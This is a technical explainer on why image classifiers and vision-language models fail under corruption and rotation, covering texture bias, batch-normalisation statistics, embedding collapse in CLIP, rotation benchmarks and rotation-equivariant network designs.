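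Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that relying on shape makes a network robust, but one of their results does not fit that view well. The network with the 81% shape preference, trained on stylised images alone, had an mCE of 77.3, no better than the ordinary network. Its corruption error was lower than the ordinary network's for Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but higher for defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7). Some of the increase for blur probably reflects its lower clean accuracy, which was 60.2% against 76.1%. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail, and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

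Stylised training makes texture useless and also gives the network a much greater variety of images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects. They trained versions of a small network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories. Some versions trained first on edge maps, which are line drawings that software extracts from photographs and contain shape but no texture. All versions except the ordinary one then had a second stage of training that mixed in ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% clean accuracy. The middle columns show how many answers matched the shape or the texture in 100 cue-conflict images.

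| Training images | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on plain edge maps used shape far more than the ordinary network and was slightly less robust. The most robust network had only a modest preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape preference is a by-product. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they deliberately increased the shape preference and robustness did not improve. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise found no consistent link between shape preference and robustness across the 48 networks they compared. The networks with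 the strongest shape preference in that group had the lowest accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the test's texture images also contain colours and pieces of outline, and that the borrowed texture gets more weight because it covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of evidence at a time. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that kept the main edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the whole object, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

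| Model | Texture weakened | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

On this evidence, the older ResNet-50 depended most on the shapes of small parts. By Burgert and colleagues' measure, the filter left about half of the texture, so their test does not show how well a network would do with none. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which may themselves cause errors. Even so, the results suggest a more modest version of the texture explanation, in which older networks relied on small local features of any kind, which noise and heavy blur can also damage.

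The table is also relevant to how architectures differ. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) found that convolutional networks favour texture, while transformers are almost balanced. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, however, the plain vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training. Much of the apparent advantage of transformers may therefore come from their training.

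For models trained on captioned pictures, the evidence linking a preference for texture to errors on noisy images is only correlational so far. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of one such vision transformer from the start of training to epoch 65 (the 65th pass through the training data). Its preference for texture and its relative loss of accuracy under Gaussian noise both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. Many other properties of the model also change during training, so this can't show that relying less on texture made it more robust. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary vision encoders still favour texture and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Given the edge-map experiment, this shift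 is only weak evidence that they would do better on noisy images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that several assumptions about such biases have failed in large comparisons, and looks for robust features directly instead.

### Stored averages inside the network

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the responses of each filter within a standard range. If z is a response, the layer computes

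z′ = (z − μ) / σ,

where μ is the filter's average response and σ its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses fixed values saved from the training data, so that a photograph gets the same label whichever other photographs the network processes with it. The saved values are right for clean images and can be wrong for damaged ones.

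Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter responds to dark round spots such as a terrier's eye. On clean photographs its average response is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and its response to an eye is 4. The layer turns this into (4 − 2)/1 = 2, a strong signal. Fog halves the contrast and all the filter's responses, so the average falls to 1, the standard deviation to 0.5 and the response to the eye to 2. Using the values saved from clean photographs, the layer now computes (2 − 2)/1 = 0, the same result as for an average patch of a clean photograph. Values calculated from foggy photographs would restore the signal, since (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2. The same error can occur in hundreds of filters, and each layer passes the shifted values on to the next.

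Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this explanation by replacing the saved values with ones calculated from the damaged images. They used no labels and did not change the network's weights. The mCE of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 convolutional networks they tested improved, often by about ten points of mCE. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently found a similar rise in accuracy, from 39.2% to 48.7%, after correcting the values on as few as 32 images. These experiments show that wrong averages cause some of the errors, whether or not the correction is a practical remedy.

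It also shows that the network still held much of the information needed for the right answer. Mummadi and colleagues found the same when they retrained only the learned scales and shifts of the normalisation layers on damaged images, which raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. The filters, learned from clean photographs, could evidently still pick out useful features from blurred ones.

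In tests by Schneider and colleagues, image corruption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 percentage points, and correcting the averages and variances restored 11.5 of them, a little under a third. This supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that differences in averages and variances mostly explain the loss. They also found that the error rate rose with the distance between the averages for clean and corrupted images, even after the correction, but this is a correlation, and more severe corruption could increase both.

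Batch normalisation is not the underlying cause either. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with two alternatives to it that store no averages, and these had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, only slightly better than the uncorrected original. They infer that the responses shift in these networks too, but that the later weights absorb the shift, which makes it harder to correct. Training data makes a larger difference. A network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 51.7 without correction. Correcting the averages lowered this only to 51.6, and made the score of a larger version slightly worse.

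The explanation does not apply directly to vision transformers, because they normally use layer normalisation. This calculates its averages separately for each image, so it has no saved values that could become outdated.

### Shrinking differences between embeddings

CLIP is a vision-language model that OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions. An image encoder turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that forms a vector of length one. A text encoder does the same for captions such as "a photo of a terrier", and CLIP labels the photograph using the caption with the most similar embedding. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) studied how corruption affects the image embeddings in versions of CLIP that use vision transformers. The largest version they tested correctly classified 39.6% of ImageNet-C photographs at the highest severity, and 27.4% under Gaussian noise.

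Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the embeddings lie. With C categories, average embedding m_c for category c and overall average m, the between-class variance is

V = (1/C) × the sum over all categories of ‖m_c − m‖².

Within-class variance measures in the same way how far single images lie from the average of their own category. Both this and the between-class variance fell as severity increased for all 15 corruptions, which Bao and colleagues call embedding variance collapse. Foggy images of terriers and lorries end up closer together than clear ones. On CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted set of small photographs in 100 categories, the correlation between accuracy and between-class variance was 0.98 across 76 settings (every corruption at every severity, plus the clean images).

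They explain the collapse with a simplified mathematical model with two categories. Each embedding is a mixture of four ingredients: the class signal with strength a, irrelevant content such as the background with strength b, a pattern that the corruption adds to every image with strength d, and random noise with strength n. The last two grow with the severity s. Because the encoder scales every embedding to the same length, anything the corruption adds leaves less room for the rest, and

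between-class variance = a / (a + b + s²(d + n)),
within-class variance = (b + s²n) / (a + b + s²(d + n)).

With a = 4, b = 4, d = 6 and n = 2, both variances are 0.5 on clean images (s = 0). They are 0.25 and 0.375 at s = 1, and 0.10 and 0.30 at s = 2. The within-class variance falls only if the shared pattern is strong enough compared with the random noise. Bao and colleagues saw it fall in practice, so they conclude that the encoder puts a good deal of information about the damage itself into the embedding. Similarly, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Ramos and colleagues found that visual features record how a camera took a picture and how software processed it, and that this information can outweigh the content.

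A correlation of 0.98 does not show that the collapse causes the errors. If an image's similarities to all the captions shrank by the same factor, their order would stay the same and so would the label. An error occurs when the added pattern or noise resembles a wrong caption strongly enough to outweigh the remaining class signal. It therefore seems better to treat the between-class variance as an indicator of how much class signal is left.

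Bao and colleagues went beyond correlation by adjusting CLIP's layer normalisation weights during testing to push the predicted categories apart, using the model's own guesses in place of labels. The true between-class variance rose, and accuracy on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity increased from 35.8% to 44.1%. This supports their account, but their method also adjusts the caption embeddings, so the higher variance may not explain the whole gain.

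Vision-language models that answer in text usually have an image encoder too, and some use a CLIP-type encoder, so the collapse might also affect them. However, Bao and colleagues measured only CLIP's own classifications. For models that answer in text, *Edge Reliability Gap* proposes an explanation closer to the first one in this section. Encoders that shrink every picture to one fixed size may lose fine detail more readily under blur than those that process a large picture in tiles. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because the models it compares also differ in size and numerical precision.

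## Why does turning an image mislead a recogniser?

Unlike noise or blur, turning a photograph by 90 degrees destroys no detail, because it moves the pixels without changing their values. A classifier can still fail on the turned picture because convolution handles shifts by design, but the network has to learn to handle rotations in training.

### One filter and one edge

Suppose a filter responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and light on the right, and a patch of nine pixels contains such an edge. Dark pixels have the value 0 and light ones 10.

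| | Filter weights | Upright patch | Turned 90° anticlockwise | Turned 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Middle row | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Bottom row | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Response | | 30 | 0 | −30 |

Each row of the upright patch contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 10) = 10, so the three rows give a response of 30. After a quarter turn, the left and right pixels of every row are equal and cancel out, so the response is 0. After a half turn, the response is −30, which the network replaces with zero. If the edge moves five pixels to the right without turning, the filter still produces 30, five positions further along. This property is called equivariance to shifts. It is only approximate in practice because part of the picture may leave the frame.

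Trained networks usually have filters for edges in several directions, and the same weights turned by 90 degrees would give 30 for the turned patch. But this strong response appears in a different activation map, and the next layer has learned to respond to particular combinations of maps. A unit that detects a terrier's muzzle from a horizontal edge above a dark spot will miss the muzzle when the dog lies on its side, unless the training photographs included enough sideways dogs for the network to learn a second detector. Group convolutions, which a later section covers, supply the turned copies of each filter automatically. Ordinary vision transformers, like ordinary convolutional networks, have no built-in provision for rotation. They multiply each pixel of a patch by weights specific to its position, so a turned patch produces different numbers.

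### How downsampling breaks equivariance to shifts

Even for shifts, the guarantee holds only until the network shrinks its activation maps. Azulay and Weiss traced the one-pixel failures to this step, and Zhang (2019) reproduced the fault with eight numbers in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. In this example, max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, splits the numbers into pairs and keeps the larger value from each. It turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the input shifts by one place, with the value that drops off one end reappearing at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

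Zhang's remedy, anti-aliased pooling, splits the operation into two steps. The layer first takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, which preserves shifts, and then discards every second value. Between these steps, Zhang blurs the values slightly by replacing each with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now add up to 3, whereas without the blur they added up to 2 and 4.

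With the strongest blur tested on ImageNet, ResNet-50 gave two shifted versions of a photograph the same label 2.1 percentage points more often than without blur. Doubling the number of layers raised this agreement by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. The mean corruption error fell from 76.4 to 73.4.

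Anti-aliasing did not make the networks fully invariant. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on pictures much smaller than those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They blame the steps that follow the blur. In their example, two copies of a signal, one place apart, become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and downsampling, and both add up to 8. If the next layer discards every value below 5, the first copy disappears but the second keeps its 6. A small network with no downsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as an ordinary one (roughly 80%), but this design needs too much computation to be practical for large pictures.

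Larger models have made labels more stable when an image shifts slightly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop given to a model by one pixel, mimicking a tiny camera movement. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 93.5% of photographs, compared with 86.5% for ResNet-50. Its embeddings were less stable. When Shifman and Weiss used them to find the most similar picture among 1,300 from the same category, at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the match for 38% of photographs. An image search built on such embeddings could therefore return different results for two nearly identical photographs, even if a classifier labels both correctly.

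Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the photograph, and the model processes only the highest-scoring crop. Because the rule usually picks the same part of the scene before and after a small shift, the model receives identical pixels both times. With this rule, the share of photographs for which DINOv2 kept its label rose to 98.7%, but its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

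### What a tilt costs

Engstrom and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy under combined rotations and shifts. They also searched for the worst rotation and the worst shift separately, within the same limits.

| Test set | Clean accuracy | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
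| ImageNet | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

Rotating images harmed recognition more than shifting them did on all three test sets. The search tried almost as many shifts as angles, so the number of attempts explains little of the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a classifier on a given photograph lie in separate ranges. It might fail at 10 degrees, recover at 15 and fail again at 25. The usual method of finding a network's weak points therefore works poorly, because it changes the input step by step in whichever direction increases the error. On ImageNet that method lowered accuracy only to 63.12%, about twice the accuracy in the true worst case. A developer who checks a classifier at two or three fixed angles could also easily miss its failures.

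The obvious remedy is to randomly rotate and shift the training images. This raised worst-case accuracy to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy reached only 32.90%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points to 65.96%. Training with a somewhat wider range of rotations and shifts raised the worst case to 33.86%.

Engstrom and colleagues got much better results by drawing ten random transformations of each image and training on the one that the network handled worst. Training took about six times as long, but worst-case accuracy on ImageNet rose to 52.76% and clean accuracy stayed at 76.14%. They then added voting, in which the network classifies several randomly turned and shifted copies of the picture and the most common label becomes the answer. The best combination of the two methods reached 56% worst-case accuracy.

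The paper compares this 56% with the 34% from random augmentation, but only the 56% includes voting. With voting, random augmentation reached 47%, so choosing harder training examples accounts for about nine points of the 22-point difference.

Some of what a network learns from rotated training images may also be specific to how the software fills the corners that rotation leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled them with black. When they trained with black corners and tested with corners that mirrored the picture, or the reverse, accuracy dropped significantly. A photograph taken with a tilted camera has no empty corners, so these tests may not exactly predict accuracy on such photographs.

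### Objects turned in three dimensions

Turning an object, rather than its photograph, also changes which side faces the camera. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, correctly labelled 83.2% of ordinary views, but in random poses its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

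That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's position and distance, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close. In another test, Alcorn and colleagues isolated rotation by starting from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changing only one angle at random. The typical failure rate was between 69% and 83%, depending on the axis, and the smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. The starting poses came from the random search, so many may already have been unusual. The network could well tolerate a larger turn from an ordinary pose, such as a bus photographed from the front.

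Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the training photographs are partly responsible, since people seldom photograph a bus from below. Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, were far easier for the network to recognise. They also added unusual poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. Little of this improvement carried over to seven other objects from the same categories, where the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. Azulay and Weiss found the same kind of partial invariance when images were shifted.

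Training on more images of objects in unusual poses might help, but *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that these would be hard to collect. The best networks of the time trained on hundreds of millions of photographs, and people rarely photograph objects in odd poses. Generating the images instead would require a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist.

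People do much better if they have time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people, five image classifiers and seven vision-language models on 147 rendered images of 51 objects. Each chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows some of the models.

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
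| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The choice of images puts the networks at a disadvantage, because nearly half of the turned images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, still well below the nearly perfect score of people with unlimited time.

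People's results at 40 milliseconds look similar to the classifiers' results, but their mistakes were different. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, often because of a misleading detail. All five mistook a turned stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its legs, while most people got it right even at a glance. People struggled more when the overall shape was ambiguous, as with a jellyfish that could have been a lampshade. This difference fits the evidence that classifiers rely heavily on small local features. People also seem to do extra work when an object is not upright, since earlier psychological research cited in *Progress and limitations* found that the time they need to recognise it grows in proportion to the angle.

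Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had unlimited time, so at least one vision-language model could recognise turned objects well by 2024. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether this ability came from a better way of processing the image or from different training data.

### Naming the turn

Recognising a terrier in a turned photograph is a different ability from telling how far the photograph has been turned. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the second ability in *RotBench*. They turned photographs anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked vision-language models to pick the angle from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the models' results without extra help on the smaller of the two sets, which has 50 photographs.

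| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The figures for people are probably a little high, because Niu and colleagues dropped photographs that at least two of their three human judges got wrong. But the gap is far too large to be explained by dropping those photographs.

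For every model in the table except the small Qwen model, the results at 90 and 270 degrees add up to roughly 100%, as one would expect if the models can tell that a picture is on its side but guess which side. Niu and colleagues found support for this reading in a separate test. They turned 300 photographs a quarter turn in each direction and asked GPT-4o only whether the turn was clockwise or anticlockwise. It answered "anticlockwise" for 507 of the 600 images. GPT-5 was less biased on a smaller version of this test but, as the table shows, did no better at naming the angle.

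Captions, depth maps and instructions to reason step by step did not consistently help. Niu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but whenever it improved on pictures turned 90 degrees, it got worse on those turned 270 degrees, and vice versa.

Niu and colleagues found one method that worked. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model how far each version was turned, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the majority. One version is always upright and one always upside down, the two positions that GPT-4o identifies well. Its accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. The method needs four calls to the model for every picture and only works if the possible angles are known in advance.

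A model can score poorly on RotBench and still recognise what is in a turned picture. GPT-4o was tested both on RotBench and in the study by Ollikka and colleagues, where it chose the right label for 84.8% of the turned objects. The two tests use different images and numbers of options, so one can't compare the scores directly. Reading a turned page is a further task, and a later section describes the tests for it.

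Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, found a similar gap for objects. Their test, OR-Bench, uses pairs of photographs of a product on a turntable, so the object turns about its vertical axis while the camera stays still. Nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting whether the object had turned, and all twelve models averaged 87.8%. The models did much worse at classifying the turn as small, medium or large, averaging 40.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. The newest model, GPT-5.4, reached 53.1%.

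When asked to choose the exact angle from a list, three of the open models picked 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, although the correct answers were spread over nine angles. They gave much the same answers when the researchers removed the pictures, so the bias seems to come largely from the models' language training, in which right angles are presumably common. People scored only 56.5% on the exact angle, but their errors were usually small, such as mistaking 30 degrees for 45.

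The models' internal states contain more information about the turn than their answers do. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the size of the turn from the last internal state before the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers of small, medium or large. The probe had the advantage of training on the task, but the gap remained when the researchers trained such probes on other data. They then built a small decoder that reads this information from an early visual layer and gives it to the model as text. This raised average accuracy over the eight OR-Bench tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points, so the models could use the information in that form.

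Some information about rotation may also weaken inside the image encoder. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye et al., 2025) probed several vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, and got better results from the middle layers than from the last one. A vision-language model that receives only the last layer's output might therefore miss some of the information about rotation that was available earlier in the encoder.

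Small turns are also difficult to identify. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object, with the object turned by 15 degrees in the second, and asked for the direction and angle of the turn. The model got only one condition right, a turn to the right. When an object had tilted down, it answered "up" and explained that the top was visible. The test is small, but this error is informative because the model described a feature of one picture instead of the change between the two.

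### Imagining the turn

Predicting how a picture would look after a turn, without seeing the turned version, is a harder task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, built RotOutBench to compare this with ordinary reading. It includes 342 short strings that form another readable string when turned upside down, as 86 becomes 98. Each model reads the original, reads the turned version, and separately predicts the turned version from the original alone.

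| Model | Reads original | Reads turned version | Predicts turned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.20% | 96.20% | 2.34% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.83% | 99.12% | 2.05% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.32% | 96.49% | 6.14% |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 made the best predictions of the nine models. The high scores in the middle column are weaker evidence than they appear. The turned strings consist of ordinary upright characters, so reading 98 correctly does not show that a model can read upside-down letters.

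The failure to predict also occurs without an image. When Wang, Liu and colleagues gave models the strings as typed text, the models still repeated them easily but struggled to say what they would become after a half turn. The task requires swapping each character for its upside-down counterpart and reversing the order, and the difficulty may come from this procedure rather than the picture. Explaining the rule in the prompt did not consistently help. The researchers also found that Qwen3.5-VL-9B's internal state while predicting came close to its state when reading the turned image, but the final step still favoured the original string.

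The results for pictures were less extreme. On 68 images whose meaning changes when they are upside down, the models correctly described 41% to 59% of the turned versions when shown them, but only 9% to 26% when they had to predict them unseen. When they had to choose the turned version from four candidates, they did about as well as guessing, or worse.

All nine models are small and have open weights, so RotOutBench provides little evidence about the largest commercial models. Those do better on related tasks, but still not well. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy at mental rotation by 90 degrees ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views into one consistent layout. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.0% on a version with no rotation and 64.0% on one with a rotation of 23 degrees, while the older Claude Sonnet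 4 scored 23.0% on both. A larger rotation can be easier, since the best Gemini model in the same test scored 60.7% at 45 degrees and 78.0% at 90. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Claude models improved so much on the unrotated version within a few generations that current models may already score higher than these.

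## Can a recogniser be built so that rotation does not matter?

Engineers have two main ways to design a recogniser that is insensitive to rotation. They can give the network rotated copies of every filter, so that it detects a sideways muzzle as readily as an upright one, or they can turn each picture upright before an ordinary network classifies it. The alternative to both is rotation augmentation, which adds rotated pictures to the training set.

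### Turned copies of every filter

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extends convolution from shifts to quarter-turns. A group is a set of transformations where doing any two in succession has the same effect as one in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. The quarter-turns form a group of four: e, which leaves the picture unchanged, and r, r² and r³, which turn it by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two half-turns make e, and r³ undoes r. A quarter-turn moves the pixel at (a, b), measured from the centre, to (−b, a), so every pixel lands on the grid. Adding all shifts by whole pixels gives a larger group, p4.

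The first layer applies the filter ψ to the image I at every position and in all four orientations. For each member g of p4, it computes

[I ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y I(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where y runs over the pixels. This is called lifting, because one flat image becomes a stack of four maps, one per angle. Later layers receive such a stack F, so their filters have four planes too, and the sum runs over all positions and angles h:

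[F ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

To prove equivariance, let u be a turn or shift and write L_u I for the transformed image, whose value at y is I(u⁻¹y). Then:

1. By definition, [L_u I ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y I(u⁻¹y) ψ(g⁻¹y).
2. Replacing y by uy gives Σ_y I(y) ψ(g⁻¹uy). The sum stays the same because u only rearranges the pixels.
3. Since g⁻¹u = (u⁻¹g)⁻¹, this equals [I ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g).

The layer therefore produces the same numbers for the rotated image as for the original, but at new positions and angles. The same steps work for later layers, with h in place of y.

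The edge filter from the previous section, with weights −1, 0, 1 in every row, shows the effect.

| Copy of the filter | Upright patch | Turned 90° anticlockwise | Turned 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Turned 90° | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Turned 180° | −30 | 0 | 30 |
| Turned 270° | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Largest response | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each turn of the patch moves the four responses down one row. This property is called equivariance. Pooling over the group means taking the largest of the four responses, which is 30 every time, so the result is invariant to the turns.

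The network should not pool over angles too early, because pooling discards each edge's direction. A muzzle detector uses that direction to check that an edge lies across the line joining it to the dark spot. Cohen and Welling compared early and late pooling on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits at random angles, 12,000 of them for training and validation. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. A network that pooled over the angles after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that pooled only at the end misclassified 2.28%, a record at the time. Quarter-turn filters also helped on upright photographs. On CIFAR-10, they cut one network's error from 9.44% to 8.84%, perhaps because edges and small parts occur at many angles even when the whole object is upright.

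Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights roughly constant. Each filter still produces four maps, so a typical layer has twice as many input maps and twice as many output maps, and needs about four times as many multiplications.

Symmetry can also save computation if the network keeps its width instead. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) does this for mirror images by sorting a layer's features into those that stay the same when the image is mirrored and those that change sign. An equivariant layer never mixes the two kinds, so its table of weights splits into two blocks, each a quarter of the original size, and the arithmetic falls by about half. *Quick ViTs* (2025) applies the idea to quarter-turns and flips in vision transformers, and reports equal or better accuracy with less computation.

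More transformer designs have appeared since then. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, cover every finite set of planar rotations and reflections, including 60-degree rotations with hexagonal patches. Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, report better image classification than earlier networks of this kind. The tests often use images with no natural upright orientation. Ông and Bökman used aerial photographs, and *Equi-ViT* (2026) reports accuracy that varies less with angle on tissue images.

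### Angles between the quarter-turns

A filter of three by three pixels can't turn by 30 degrees without falling between the pixels. Steerable filters avoid the problem because all their turned versions are exact mixtures of a few smooth patterns. Suppose that pattern A measures how fast brightness changes from left to right and pattern B how fast it changes from bottom to top. The edge filter turned by θ is then

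cos θ × A + sin θ × B.

If A gives 3 and B gives 4 at some position, the filter turned by 30 degrees gives 3 × 0.87 + 4 × 0.5, or about 4.6. The strongest response is 5, at 53 degrees. So the network can calculate the response at any angle from two measurements. More complicated filters need more than two basic patterns, and training determines how much of each pattern a filter contains.

*General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) measured how error changes with the number of orientations a network uses. On rotated MNIST, the error was 2.48% with one orientation, 1.02% with four, 0.84% with eight and 0.80% with twelve. It did not fall further with 16 or 20. On upright digits, the extra orientations brought no clear gain. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) points out that a network with eight orientations is exactly equivariant only to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees,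 and only approximately equivariant to rotations in between.

### Turning the picture upright first

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. An early version is the spatial transformer, which Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, placed in front of or inside a classifier. It works in three steps:

1. A small localisation network examines the image and outputs six numbers, which describe a combination of rotation, scaling, skew and shift.
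2. A grid generator uses them to calculate, for every pixel of the new image, which point (x, y) of the old image it should come from.
3. A sampler blends the old pixels around that point, giving the pixel in column m and row n the weight max(0, 1 − |x − m|) × max(0, 1 − |y − n|).

The weights in the third step change smoothly with x and y, so the classifier's errors can train the localisation network without labelled angles. On rotated digits the error fell from 1.2% to 0.7%, though the test differs from Cohen and Welling's, so the figures are not comparable. The method does not guarantee that rotation won't matter, because the localisation network is an ordinary network and can get the angle of a turned picture wrong.

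Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, added the guarantee. Let h(x) be the turn that a canonicaliser finds in image x, and f any classifier. The combined system outputs f(h(x)⁻¹x), the label of the image after undoing that turn. If the canonicaliser is equivariant, turning the image by g turns its answer by g as well, so h(gx) = g h(x). The classifier then receives

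h(gx)⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x,

the same picture as before. A small group-convolutional network can supply h, and the large classifier needs no symmetry at all.

On rotated MNIST, an ordinary network had an error of 4.90%, or 3.30% with rotation augmentation. A canonicaliser with 64 angles lowered it to 1.99%, compared with 2.28% for a quarter-turn group network. Canonicalisers also show the classifier many random angles early in training, so Kaba and colleagues checked whether that alone explained the gain. They trained a new classifier behind a frozen, already trained canonicaliser. The error was 2.05%, so most of the benefit came from turning the images. Adding angles barely slowed their system, but each increase slowed group networks.

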